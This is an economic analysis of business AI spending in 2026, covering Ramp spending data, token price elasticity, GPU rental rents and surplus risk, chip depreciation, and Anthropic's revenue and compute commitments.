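Ramp, which provides company cards and pays suppliers' bills for more than 70,000 American businesses, has much firmer figures. In June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* ranked firms by AI spending per employee and found that the top 1% spent $7,449 per employee a month, which is the source of the widely repeated $7,500 figure. Ramp counts subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented GPUs as AI spending. The latest figures are in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, a November report by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

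| Firms ranked by AI spending per employee | Monthly spending, June report | Monthly spending, October 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 | about $10,200 | 37% |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |

The heaviest users therefore spend more than they did when the limits took effect. Spending at the median firm rose by the largest percentage, but only by about $5 a month. Uber's $1,500 limit is about 90 times what the median firm spends per employee.

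The top 1% is a small group, and its figures change as late transactions arrive. Ramp first put the group's July spending at about $7,400 and later revised that to about $8,000. Ramp's customers are also unusual, in that 56.8% of them paid for AI in October, while about a fifth of firms in the Census Bureau's survey used it. Ramp also sells software for controlling AI costs, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

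A survey from the Atlanta Fed (2026) found lower spending at the top of the range. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in all of 2026, and the top 10% expected to spend at least $2,800, or about $233 a month. Both sources show that a small share of firms accounts for most of the spending, and Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. The data firm YipitData, whose figures 许 cites, found that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers brought in 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. The two estimates differ partly because they cover different customers, but both mean that a few thousand budget decisions matter more to the AI companies than what the typical employer does.

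Many of the biggest spenders are start-ups that rely on investors' money. Ramp's customers with venture capital backing spend $76 per employee a month, more than ten times as much as those owned by private equity firms. 许 describes a loop in which the investment firm Coatue invested in Anysphere, the start-up behind the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere buys tokens from Anthropic, and those purchases support the value of Coatue's stake in Anthropic. Anysphere also has paying customers, so investors fund only part of its spending. But if AI shares fell and start-ups found it harder to raise money, Anthropic would lose some revenue just as its share price was falling.

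### Sending easy work to cheaper models

A company can cut its bill without using less AI by giving easier tasks to cheaper models. Wang told the Associated Press that many people use Anthropic's Opus, one of its most capable models, for everything, even writing emails. Model routing software judges how hard each request is, then sends easy ones to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Some firms make a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that these firms consider standard models good enough for most work.

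Ramp's figures give a rough idea of the savings. In September, frontier models, the most capable ones, processed about 45% of businesses' tokens but took about 68% of the spending on models. A frontier token therefore cost about two and a half times as much as any other. Suppose a company that uses only frontier models moves 60% of its tokens to models at 40% of the price. Its bill falls to 64% of what it was:

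0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

If the cheaper model fails on a fifth of that work and the company has to repeat it on a frontier model, the saving shrinks from 36% to 24%. Customers care about the cost of a finished job, so a lower price per token doesn't always save them money.

Open-weight models can save much more. Vontobel, a Swiss asset manager, calculates that a model as good as GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and that open-weight models now offer similar quality for well under a dollar. Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek's v4 model and said the switch saved it millions of dollars and improved results on many of its main tasks. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said routing had in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grew exponentially.

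It is less clear how many companies have followed them. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that open-weight models handled 75% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, up from 27%. PYMNTS reports that Chinese models had overtaken American ones there by June. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch between models, and open-weight models' share of tokens overstates their share of spending. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as the others, 75% of the tokens would account for only 23% of the spending.

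Ramp's customers have switched much less. Only 6.4% of those that paid for AI in August used a service like OpenRouter, and some of them used it to reach closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* argues that people may be overrating the growth of Chinese models in business, and found no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic. Most switching on Ramp has been from a company's best model to a cheaper one from the same company, so OpenAI and Anthropic keep those customers but earn less for each job.

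Open-weight models can also lower bills at firms that never use them, because the leading companies have to compete with them. At the end of July, OpenAI cut prices by up to 80% on two of its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. According to 许, the Chinese company Moonshot had released the open-weight model Kimi K3 three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its own cuts in August. Landymore wrote in June that AI companies were in effect subsidising tokens to win customers, and suggested that prices might never be lower. Prices have since fallen a long way. Anthropic had some room to cut its prices, because it spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter.

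### Do lower prices bring in more money?

Whether price cuts hurt the AI companies depends on price elasticity, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Take a company that pays $1,000 a month for tokens. If the price halves and its use rises by 80%, it pays $900:

$1,000 × 0.5 × 1.8 = $900

The company is using far more AI, yet its spending has fallen by 10%. Use has to double to keep the AI companies' revenue the same. Economists call demand elastic if a lower price raises total spending, and inelastic if a lower price reduces it.

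Optimists expect demand for AI to be highly elastic. They often cite the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In June, Flight treated this as a minor consideration and warned that investors were assuming a shortage of compute far into the future. By August he was more hopeful, and in *Elastic Expectations*, Flight (2026) tentatively concluded that demand was elastic. He noted that average token prices had fallen by 40% since the end of June, but that spending per employee in July had risen by 49% among Ramp's top 1% of firms, 25% among the top 10% and 9% at the median. GPU rents had also recovered from their June lows, which suggested that cheaper tokens had not reduced demand for compute.

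The next two months did not fit that conclusion. 许 reports that Kharazian found almost no growth in token spending in August and September. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, puts growth at 42% in July and 1.5% over the following two months. August holidays may explain part of the slowdown. On 28 October, eight days after Griffin's interview, Flight returned to the subject in Citadel Securities' *Tokenomics 2.0* (2026).

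Goldman Sachs warned in September that investment in compute could continue only if token use grew faster than prices fell. By its estimate, total use had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, but use of the most profitable frontier models had grown only half as fast. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, suggested that the supposedly unlimited demand for compute might exist only when compute is almost free.

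In Ramp's October figures, the average price per million tokens had fallen by 21% in a month, so use had to rise by 27% to keep spending level. Customers' token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, which implies that use rose by roughly 28%. Demand was therefore almost exactly on the line between elastic and inelastic, and customers spent about all of the savings on more AI.

This probably overstates how much of the extra use came from lower prices, since some of it would have happened anyway. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by a percentage point in October, for example, and agents keep improving. But companies need time to find uses that are only worthwhile at the new prices. Customer service departments, which can often manage with cheap, fast models, accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in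 June. Engineering still accounted for 72%, but its spending was below its summer peak.

Customers have also had little time to respond. YipitData found that average prices fell by only 6% in the first five months of 2026, which would mean most of the drop came in the summer and autumn. Ramp dates the start earlier, reporting a 41% fall from a peak in March to early September. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, an Axios article published two days after Griffin's interview, points out that no single price covers all AI use. The indexes differ on timing and level, but by October they all showed a steep fall in prices.

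### What the AI companies' sales show

Anthropic's accounts cover customers everywhere, while Ramp sees only its own. They show very fast growth through September.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | about $3.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | almost $17 billion |

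Tully reports that the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in the S-1. A company can reach that level with only seven programmers if each has a bill of $1,220 a month. Many of these customers were probably small accounts that grew, so the figure reflects bigger bills as well as new business. Even so, a twelvefold rise in about a year makes it unlikely that companies are giving up on AI.

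Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.3 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.9 billion in the second. According to SnipVote, Anthropic attributed about $600 million in lost revenue growth to price cuts in its filing, which would explain less than half of the difference. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's amended S-1 that the company's dollar growth stalled as well, but "stalled" is too strong for a company whose revenue rose by about 45% in three months.

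Anthropic's strong third-quarter revenue is also compatible with almost no growth after July. Its revenue averaged $3.87 billion a month in the second quarter. If it had jumped by 42% in July, as spending on Ramp did, and then stayed flat, third-quarter revenue would have been $16.5 billion, close to the actual figure. Monthly revenue may have followed a different path.

Less is known about OpenAI, which is still private and, according to 许, inclined to postpone its share sale until 2027. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, well ahead of Anthropic at the time. Much of that came from consumers, whose subscriptions don't depend on company budgets. Among Ramp's customers, 40.6% paid OpenAI in October and 44.8% paid Anthropic. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, rose 2.2 percentage points in a month to 6.3%, and Kharazian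 expects it to push prices down further. An early December report that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter revenue targets suggests that the slowdown continued after the summer.

### Are customers cutting back?

The evidence supports Griffin's remark that companies are examining their bills, but so far they have mostly reduced waste and the price of each job. Total AI spending on Ramp rose by 1.65% in October to a new peak, which would be about 22% a year if it continued. Token spending with Anthropic grew by only 0.5% that month, or about 6% a year at the same pace. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares at their first-day closing price needs its revenue to grow by 26% a year for a decade, even if it reaches a 30% profit margin.

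One month is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast, and Anthropic could grow faster among consumers, abroad or at companies too large to use Ramp. But slow growth in customers' spending would be enough to make AI shares overpriced, even without cuts, and by October growth on Ramp had become about that slow.

Agents that start work without waiting for a person could speed up growth again, because their token use would not be tied to office hours. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, checked for such agents by looking at which days Ramp's customers use tokens. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. It accounted for 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and only 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. These figures suggest that people still start most of the work,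 and that the growth in use up to September did not come from agents running by themselves. They don't rule out long jobs, since an agent can work for hours after a single request.

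## What would a surplus of AI chips do to prices?

Owners of AI chips pay for them long before they know how many customers they will have. If demand grows more slowly than the stock of chips, the hourly rent for a chip has to fall. It could fall a long way, because by December 2026 the newest chips were renting for several times what they cost to own and run. But those rents had risen since the summer, so there was little sign yet of a general surplus.

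### Empty seats and idle chips

Griffin compared GPUs with airline seats. 龙 reports his argument that an airline gains by selling an empty seat even for $20, so fares go into free fall whenever airlines have too many seats. The flight leaves anyway, and one more passenger adds very little to its cost. GPU time is similar because nobody can store an unused hour and sell it later.

Suppose a company buys a GPU for $40,000 and rents it out 80% of the time for five years. That comes to 35,040 hours, so each hour has to recover $1.14 of the purchase price:

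$40,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 × 0.8) = $1.14

Running the chip might cost another $0.40 an hour. A recent GPU, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws about two kilowatts, so its electricity costs $0.16 an hour at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Repairs, staff and space account for the rest. If the company also wants to earn 9% a year on its money, it needs to charge about $1.87 an hour.

Once the company owns the chip, it can't recover the $40,000 by leaving the chip idle. Renting it out at $0.60 an hour still earns 20 cents an hour more than switching it off, so the company will accept that price if nobody offers more. Rivals with idle chips will do the same, and they will undercut one another until the rent either attracts enough new customers or falls to the marginal cost of $0.40.

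At $0.60, the chip brings in about $1,400 a year after running costs. Five years of that income is worth about $5,500 today, so the company has lost 86% of its investment even though the chip is used as much as planned.

GPU owners are somewhat better protected from a surplus than airlines are, because many of their customers sign contracts for one to three years, while airlines sell most seats within a few months of the flight. A surplus would first hurt owners who rent by the hour or whose contracts are about to end. Owners with longer contracts would keep their income for as long as their customers could pay.

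### What GPUs rent for

Nvidia introduced its A100 chip in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200, part of its Blackwell generation, in 2024. Several firms publish rental prices for them.

| Date | Chip | Rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| Spring 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | completed rentals |
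| 28 November 2026 | H100 | $2.95 | implied market price |
| Early September 2026 | B200 | $5.52 and $6.38 | two indexes |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | $6.62 and $8.92 | the same two indexes |

The contract prices come from *GPU and Compute Economics*, a set of notes on other people's research. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, also reports a 40% rise from the October 2025 low. The later H100 prices come from two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 prices come from InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, which takes the lower figures from SemiAnalysis and the higher ones from Ornn.

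Estimates of rents differ a good deal between sources. Ornn's December rent for a B200 is 35% above SemiAnalysis's. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53, but completed rentals averaged $2.74, probably because large customers negotiate discounts. A small change in one index is therefore weak evidence about the market.

The indexes differ less on the direction of prices. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a 钛媒体 article based on figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reports that the price of renting a B200 for immediate use rose 28% between May and November.

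Rents have fallen sharply before. In 2023, when H100s were very scarce, some customers paid $4 an hour or more. By October 2025 the price was $1.70, less than half that. Flight cites prices from the prediction market Kalshi which imply that H100 rents fell another 41% between a peak in May 2026 and a low in June. That was something close to Griffin's "freefall", but it lasted only weeks. By mid-August H100 rents had risen 20% from the low, which left them 29% below the peak, and the newer B200 was renting for more than in May.

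At December's rents, a new chip pays for itself in about nine months, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). With Ornn's rental price and 80% use, that implies a purchase price of roughly $45,000, close to the $40,000 in the example. Someone who expected to collect $8.92 an hour for five years would be willing to pay more than $200,000 for the chip. Buyers pay far less, which suggests that they already expect much lower rents, although a shortage of buildings with enough power also limits what a chip is worth to them.

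### How far could rents fall?

The size of the fall depends on how many more chips customers would use at lower rents. If use rises by e% for every 1% fall in rents, then

new rent ÷ old rent = (chips available ÷ chips wanted at the old rent)^(−1/e)

| Rise in use for each 1% fall in rents (e) | Fall in rents with 20% too many chips | Fall in rents with 50% too many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 18% |
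| 1% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.4% | 37% | 64% |
| 0.2% | 60% | 87% |

Businesses' use of tokens has lately risen roughly in proportion to the fall in token prices, which corresponds to the second row. Their demand for chips probably responds less to chip rents, because compute makes up only part of the price of a token. Compute was 48% of the price at Anthropic in the second quarter, so if rents halved and Anthropic passed the whole saving on to customers, its prices would fall by 24%. Customers who spent the same amount as before would then use about a third more tokens, and so about a third more chips, which is close to the third row.

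With 50% too many chips, the third row implies a B200 rent of about $3.20, down from Ornn's $8.92. That would still give the owner of a $45,000 chip a decent return. An H100 would rent for just over $1, enough to keep it running but too little to justify buying a similar chip today. Rents would fall to marginal cost only if the surplus were enormous or customers could find hardly any use for cheap compute. Rents could drop further in the first weeks of a surplus, because companies need time to start new projects, and then partly recover.

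Long contracts give some idea of where customers and owners expect rents to go. In mid-July, according to Flight, the spot rent of an H100 was around 13% above the rate on a three-year contract. If they expected rents to fall steadily, that gap would imply a drop of about 23% over the three years. The B200's gap was 8%, which would imply a drop of 15%. Owners also offer discounts in return for certainty, so the expected fall was probably smaller than these figures.

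Since then, customers have bid up immediate use more than later use. Silicon Data reports that B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November, compared with 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year ones. Customers seem to expect the shortage to ease, but they probably wouldn't sign contracts at these prices if many of them expected a collapse. They could still be wrong and Griffin right.

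### Why old chips still rent for so much

The B200's implied rent on 28 November was $9.52 an hour, a little over three times the H100's $2.95. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips such as the B200 can produce 30 times as many tokens per second on the most demanding work as the H100's generation did a year earlier. If that ratio held for all work and customers could get as many Blackwells as they wanted, nobody would pay more than about 32 cents for an hour on an H100. Customers pay more because Blackwells are scarce and many simpler jobs don't need one.

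Better AI models also raise the value of old chips, because an hour on the same chip produces more useful answers. Galaxy reports that use of H100s and their rents jumped after recent releases of open-weight models, which customers can run on whatever chips they can find. Galaxy owns data centres, so it gains from high rents. The notes on GPU economics repeat a stronger claim, that H100s are worth more now than when they first came out, but that is doubtful because they rented for $4 or more in 2023.

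In a surplus, older chips would become unprofitable to run before newer ones. Suppose customers regard one B200 as equal to 3.2 H100s, as November's rents imply. If the B200's rent fell to $1.29, owners could charge no more than $0.40 for an H100. That would only cover its running cost, so they might as well switch it off. The B200 would still bring in three times its running cost.

Griffin was talking about chips five or six years old, which in 2026 means mainly the A100. The A100 is still useful, which is evidence against the claim that GPUs are worthless after three years. But companies bought far fewer A100s than later chips, and the A100s have aged during a shortage. Nobody has seen what happens when millions of six-year-old GPUs compete with plentiful new ones.

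### How many years will a chip earn money?

An owner who expects the $40,000 GPU to last eight years needs to recover only $0.71 of its price per hour, instead of $1.14. Changing the expected lifespan alone changes reported profits. In the table below, the chip rents for $2 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, so it brings in about $11,200 in cash a year.

| Useful life assumed | Purchase cost per rented hour | Reported profit per year |
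|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.90 | –$2,120 |
| 5 years | $1.14 | $3,210 |
| 6 years | $0.95 | $4,550 |
| 8 years | $0.71 | $6,210 |

The large cloud companies have mostly moved to longer depreciation periods. Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). theCUBE Research, an analysis firm connected with SiliconANGLE, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all reached six years in the first half of the 2020s.

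Then, on 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its equipment and Meta lengthened it. Amazon cut the figure for some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its costs for the year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta raised the figure for most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its costs by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

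Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon's explanation for both decisions, "an increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Amazon's decision is more informative than Meta's because it reduced the company's own profits. Meta may still be right about its equipment, which it uses largely for its own services and can move to less demanding work as it ages.

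Critics think even five years is too long. According to the National Law Review, Burry assumed a life of two to three years when he estimated that cloud companies will overstate their profits by $176 billion. Fortune (2026) reports a similar view from Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates. He contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and railway tracks, whose owners spread the cost over 40 to 45 years. He considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly share of the purchase price and a return on the money invested.

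Brightman's test suits someone deciding whether to buy a chip. But an owner will keep using a chip for as long as it earns more than its running costs, which may be years after it fails the test. Old chips do stay busy for six years, as Nvidia and theCUBE's analysts emphasise, but they may earn a poor return for much of that time. theCUBE Research expects Nvidia's rapid release of new chips to shorten their accounting lives from six years to about five.

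Griffin's doubts were about a chip's seventh to ninth years, but cloud companies write chips off over five or six years. His criticism therefore applies mostly to investors and lenders who value data centres on long forecasts of rent. Assuming both a long life and steady rents is doubly optimistic, because both depend on old chips staying in demand. The later years also matter more if rents hold steady. If a chip's income after running costs stays level for eight years, the last three years provide 30% of its present value at a 9% required return. If that income falls by a quarter every year, they provide 11%.

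If rents stayed near December's level, a B200 bought now would pay for itself in its first year. Its useful life matters to the buyer only if rents fall a long way.

### The unused fibre of 2000

Griffin also compared GPUs with "dark fibre", the optical cable that telecom companies laid during the dot-com boom and never switched on. Many of them believed internet traffic was doubling every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light down a single strand, so each could carry far more than its builders had planned.

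Estimates from the early 2000s commonly put the share of American long-distance fibre in use at 5% or less. Wholesale prices on the busiest routes fell by roughly 90% within a few years. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002, and the Singaporean company ST Telemedia then took control of it for $250 million. Internet companies later used the cheap capacity for online video and cloud computing, and Google was acquiring unused fibre by the mid-2000s.

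The telecom bust supports Griffin's point about prices, since fibre also costs very little to use once laid. But the surplus was much larger than any visible in AI. If 5% of the fibre was in use, traffic had to grow twentyfold to fill it all, which would take more than four years even if traffic doubled every year. Meanwhile, better equipment kept adding capacity.

Fibre also keeps much of its value while unused, because a strand can last for decades. A GPU will have to compete with far better chips after five years in a warehouse. A surplus of GPUs would therefore leave much less for later users than the telecom bust did, although the buildings and power connections would remain useful. But *Negative Infrastructure*, from Epistrophy Capital Research's investment newsletter, argues that the dark fibre left from the telecom bust is of little use for AI data centres. The newsletter recommends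 companies likely to benefit from new cable.

The short life of chips should also make a surplus shorter. Suppose there are 140 GPUs for every 100 that customers want, owners retire 28 a year, and demand grows by 20% a year. If nobody buys new chips, after one year there are 112 GPUs and customers want 120, so the surplus is gone. Owners would have had one bad year, but Nvidia would have gone that year without sales, so a brief surplus could do more lasting damage to its share price than to rents.

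### Is a surplus on the way?

In late November 2026, some suppliers had trouble finding customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. Brokers suggested in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use. Michael Parekh wrote in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwells from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

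SpaceX had been charging far more than others, so its 29% cut was not necessarily the start of a collapse. Its new price was about normal, given that the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had an implied market rent of $10.85 that week.

New American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips also freed some capacity. According to InternetUA's version of the TechCrunch article, Ornn saw one small dip in on-demand rental prices when the restrictions began, and Silicon Data found no effect on demand after several weeks. The head of General Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of computing would return to the market, too little to cause a severe glut.

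*Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expects about 50 to open in 2027, with more than 24 coming from 40 sites already in an advanced stage of construction. The investor Brad Gerstner thought SemiAnalysis was too optimistic and guessed that only about 25 gigawatts would open in total. At two kilowatts per GPU, the 25-gigawatt difference would power about 12 million chips.

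If Gerstner is closer to the truth, Nvidia could produce more chips than data centres can house, a danger that CFi.CN also mentions. Unsold servers would pile up while chip rents stayed high, because chips without power can't be rented. This may be part of what happened in November. If SemiAnalysis is right, chips may be scarcer than places to put them, which would protect chip rents but hurt the owners of half-empty buildings. Chip rents fall sharply only if chips and powered buildings both become plentiful and demand fails to keep up.

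Shortages of parts make a surplus less likely in the near term. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, reported in August that the price of the fast memory used in AI chips had risen 20% and that forecasters expected the next generation to cost twice as much. Factories were also short of capacity for joining memory and processor in one package. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors, "We continue to be supply constrained". Such shortages rarely last, though. A chip that pays for itself in nine months gives everyone in the supply chain a reason to expand, and the new supply tends to arrive all at once a year or two later, whether or not customers still want it.

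Falling token prices could bring on a surplus sooner. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during the year. Flight took this as a hopeful sign in August, but it reduces the margins of companies that rent chips to sell tokens. If rents rise by 28% while token prices fall by 40%, such a company has to produce 2.1 times as many tokens per rented hour for its revenue to rise as much as its rent (1.28 ÷ 0.6 = 2.1).

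Better software and newer chips have made that possible so far. If those improvements slow down, some of these companies will have to give up chips they can no longer afford. Flight also warned that a breakthrough in model design could suddenly reduce the computing needed for each answer. That could create a surplus even if no one built another data centre.

The first clear sign would probably be a lasting fall in rents for older chips. In the last week of November, the H100's implied rent rose by 2.1%.

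## Can AI revenue pay for the spending already promised?

AI revenue is far too small to pay for the chips and data centres that companies have promised to buy or rent, and would have to grow several times over within a few years to do so. Most of the large cloud companies could survive slower growth because they earn large profits from other businesses. Anthropic has enough cash to meet its commitments for more than two years, but after that it needs much higher revenue. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in, according to the latest figures available.

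### What the cloud companies are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The table also includes Oracle and uses the companies' accounts to show each one's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending.

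| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | about $220 billion | $11 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | up to $205 billion | $73 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | about $170 billion | $72 billion (year to June) |
| Meta | $72 billion | up to $145 billion | $44 billion |
| Oracle (years to May) | $21 billion | about $50 billion | –$0.4 billion |

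The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by October 2026. Amazon had little spare cash even in 2025. Its operations would have to generate over 50% more cash than in 2025 to cover the extra $89 billion it plans to spend this year.

A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, sell shares or borrow. Global Rift puts the five companies' borrowing this year at $326 billion, roughly two-fifths of their capital spending. At 6% interest, that debt would cost them about $20 billion a year. Alphabet alone earned $132 billion in 2025, so the group can easily afford that. Oracle is in a weaker position, because its free cash flow was negative before most of its AI spending began.

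The same five companies have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The count includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. The total equals about four years of spending at the 2026 rate, though the companies will pay some of it decades from now. Amazon alone had $165 billion of leases that had not yet started (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

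The data centres due to open in 2027 give a rough idea of next year's costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes projects for Anthropic that cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, roughly $35 billion for chips and $10 billion for buildings. At that price, the 50 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects would cost about $2.3 trillion, and the 25 Brad Gerstner expects about $1.1 trillion. Builders other than the five companies will pay for part of this, and some of the money has already been spent.

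### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic rents almost all of its compute, so most of its promised spending is in contracts with suppliers. Published totals for these contracts range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. The S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 left the overall figure blank, so reporters added up different parts of the filing.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) starts with $417 billion, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes as future leases of compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) starts with cloud contracts and then adds chip leases. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (KSL), a Reuters report, uses a confidential draft from September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term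 compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) cover two amendments in which Anthropic supplied its own total.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Forlini | leases of one to 20 years that start in 2026 or 2027 |
| $475 billion | Kahn | cloud compute from the main suppliers |
| $518 billion | KSL | six partners over about a decade, from the September draft |
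| $542–567 billion | Forlini | the $417 billion, plus Google chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | seven contracts for services and equipment |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | cloud compute plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | all purchase and lease obligations, from the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | the same, from the amendment of 10 November |

The last figure is the best one for most purposes, but it leaves out the Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Including them brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

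The payments stretch over almost 20 years. According to EconoTimes, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its current pace, to support the payments of 2028 to 2030.

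### How much of it Anthropic could cancel

Anthropic can leave some of the contracts much more easily than others. The terms below come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Sean, KSL and Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as a co-author.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | after a serious breach by Google |
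| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | about $161 billion | five-year leases | only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

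If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The four contracts it cannot easily leave total about $437 billion, a little under half of the $900.9 billion. Reuters put the firm share at about 80% in September, which works out to $414 billion, and Tully put it at 70% in October, which works out to $441 billion. The firm amount hardly changed, but its share fell as reporters added other contracts to the total.

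The SpaceXAI deal is the easiest to end. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so leaving at the first opportunity would save Anthropic around $100 billion. SpaceXAI can also leave on the same notice, which would hurt Anthropic if compute were still scarce. The remaining $340 billion or so includes commitments to smaller suppliers, such as $11.6 billion to Akamai, and leases that run as late as 2045. Some of that is probably firm too, so the firm total is at least $437 billion.

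Anthropic can certainly pay its bills for now. Sean reports that the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). This is more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic also completed a private share sale planned at $26 billion. The total is about $250 billion, enough to pay for the compute due until roughly the spring of 2029 even if customers' payments covered only Anthropic's other costs.

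### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares.

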